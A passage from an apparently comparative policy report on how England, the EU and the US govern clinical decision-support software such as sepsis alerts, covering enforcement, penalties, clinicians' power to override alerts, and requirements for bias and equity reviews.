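| Who can enforce | MHRA for medical devices; nobody routinely checks the two standards | National authorities, with fines | FDA for devices; the federal health department for discrimination; licensing boards for some California duties |

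England's standards cover the most software because they apply whether or not a tool is a medical device or uses AI. But where nobody checks compliance, they protect patients only at hospitals that take them seriously. The EU will have the strongest penalties. Developers or deployers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. Each member state decides whether its authorities can fine public bodies, so public hospitals in some countries may face no fines.

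The US relies more on hospitals. Joint Commission certification is voluntary, and many decision support tools are neither regulated as devices nor covered by a federal documentation requirement after December.

England's approach to overriding has one indirect strength, because safety cases often count clinicians' judgment as a control against wrong outputs. If a hospital's protocol forbids nurses to reject an alert, that control does not exist, and the safety officer should not approve a case that relies on it. This argument would do little to help a nurse who has already been disciplined for rejecting one.

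### Whether any system requires a recurring equity review

None of the three requires hospitals to compare a tool's errors between groups of patients at fixed intervals. California's SB 503 comes closest because it requires regular monitoring of risky systems, but it sets no interval.

In the EU, developers of high-risk systems must look for bias in their data. The July amendments allow deployers, including hospitals, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when that is strictly necessary to find and correct harmful bias, but state that this "does not create any obligation" to do so.

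To use this permission, the hospital must show that other data, including anonymised data, would not be enough, and it may not pass the sensitive data to anyone else. The ban on sharing makes it harder for several hospitals to pool patient records to study a small group. Each hospital could instead count the septic patients and missed cases in that group and share only the totals, if they are large enough that nobody could identify a patient.

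English public bodies also have a broader equality duty, separate from the software standards, to give due regard to eliminating discrimination in everything they do. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition software without taking reasonable steps to find out whether it was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, but the court held that the police still had their own duty to check.

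An NHS trust has the same equality duty and could face a similar challenge over its sepsis alert. The ruling gives the trust good reason to test the alert on different patient groups, and to repeat the test when the software or the patient population changes. But the trust would have to decide for itself when to test and which fairness measure to use.
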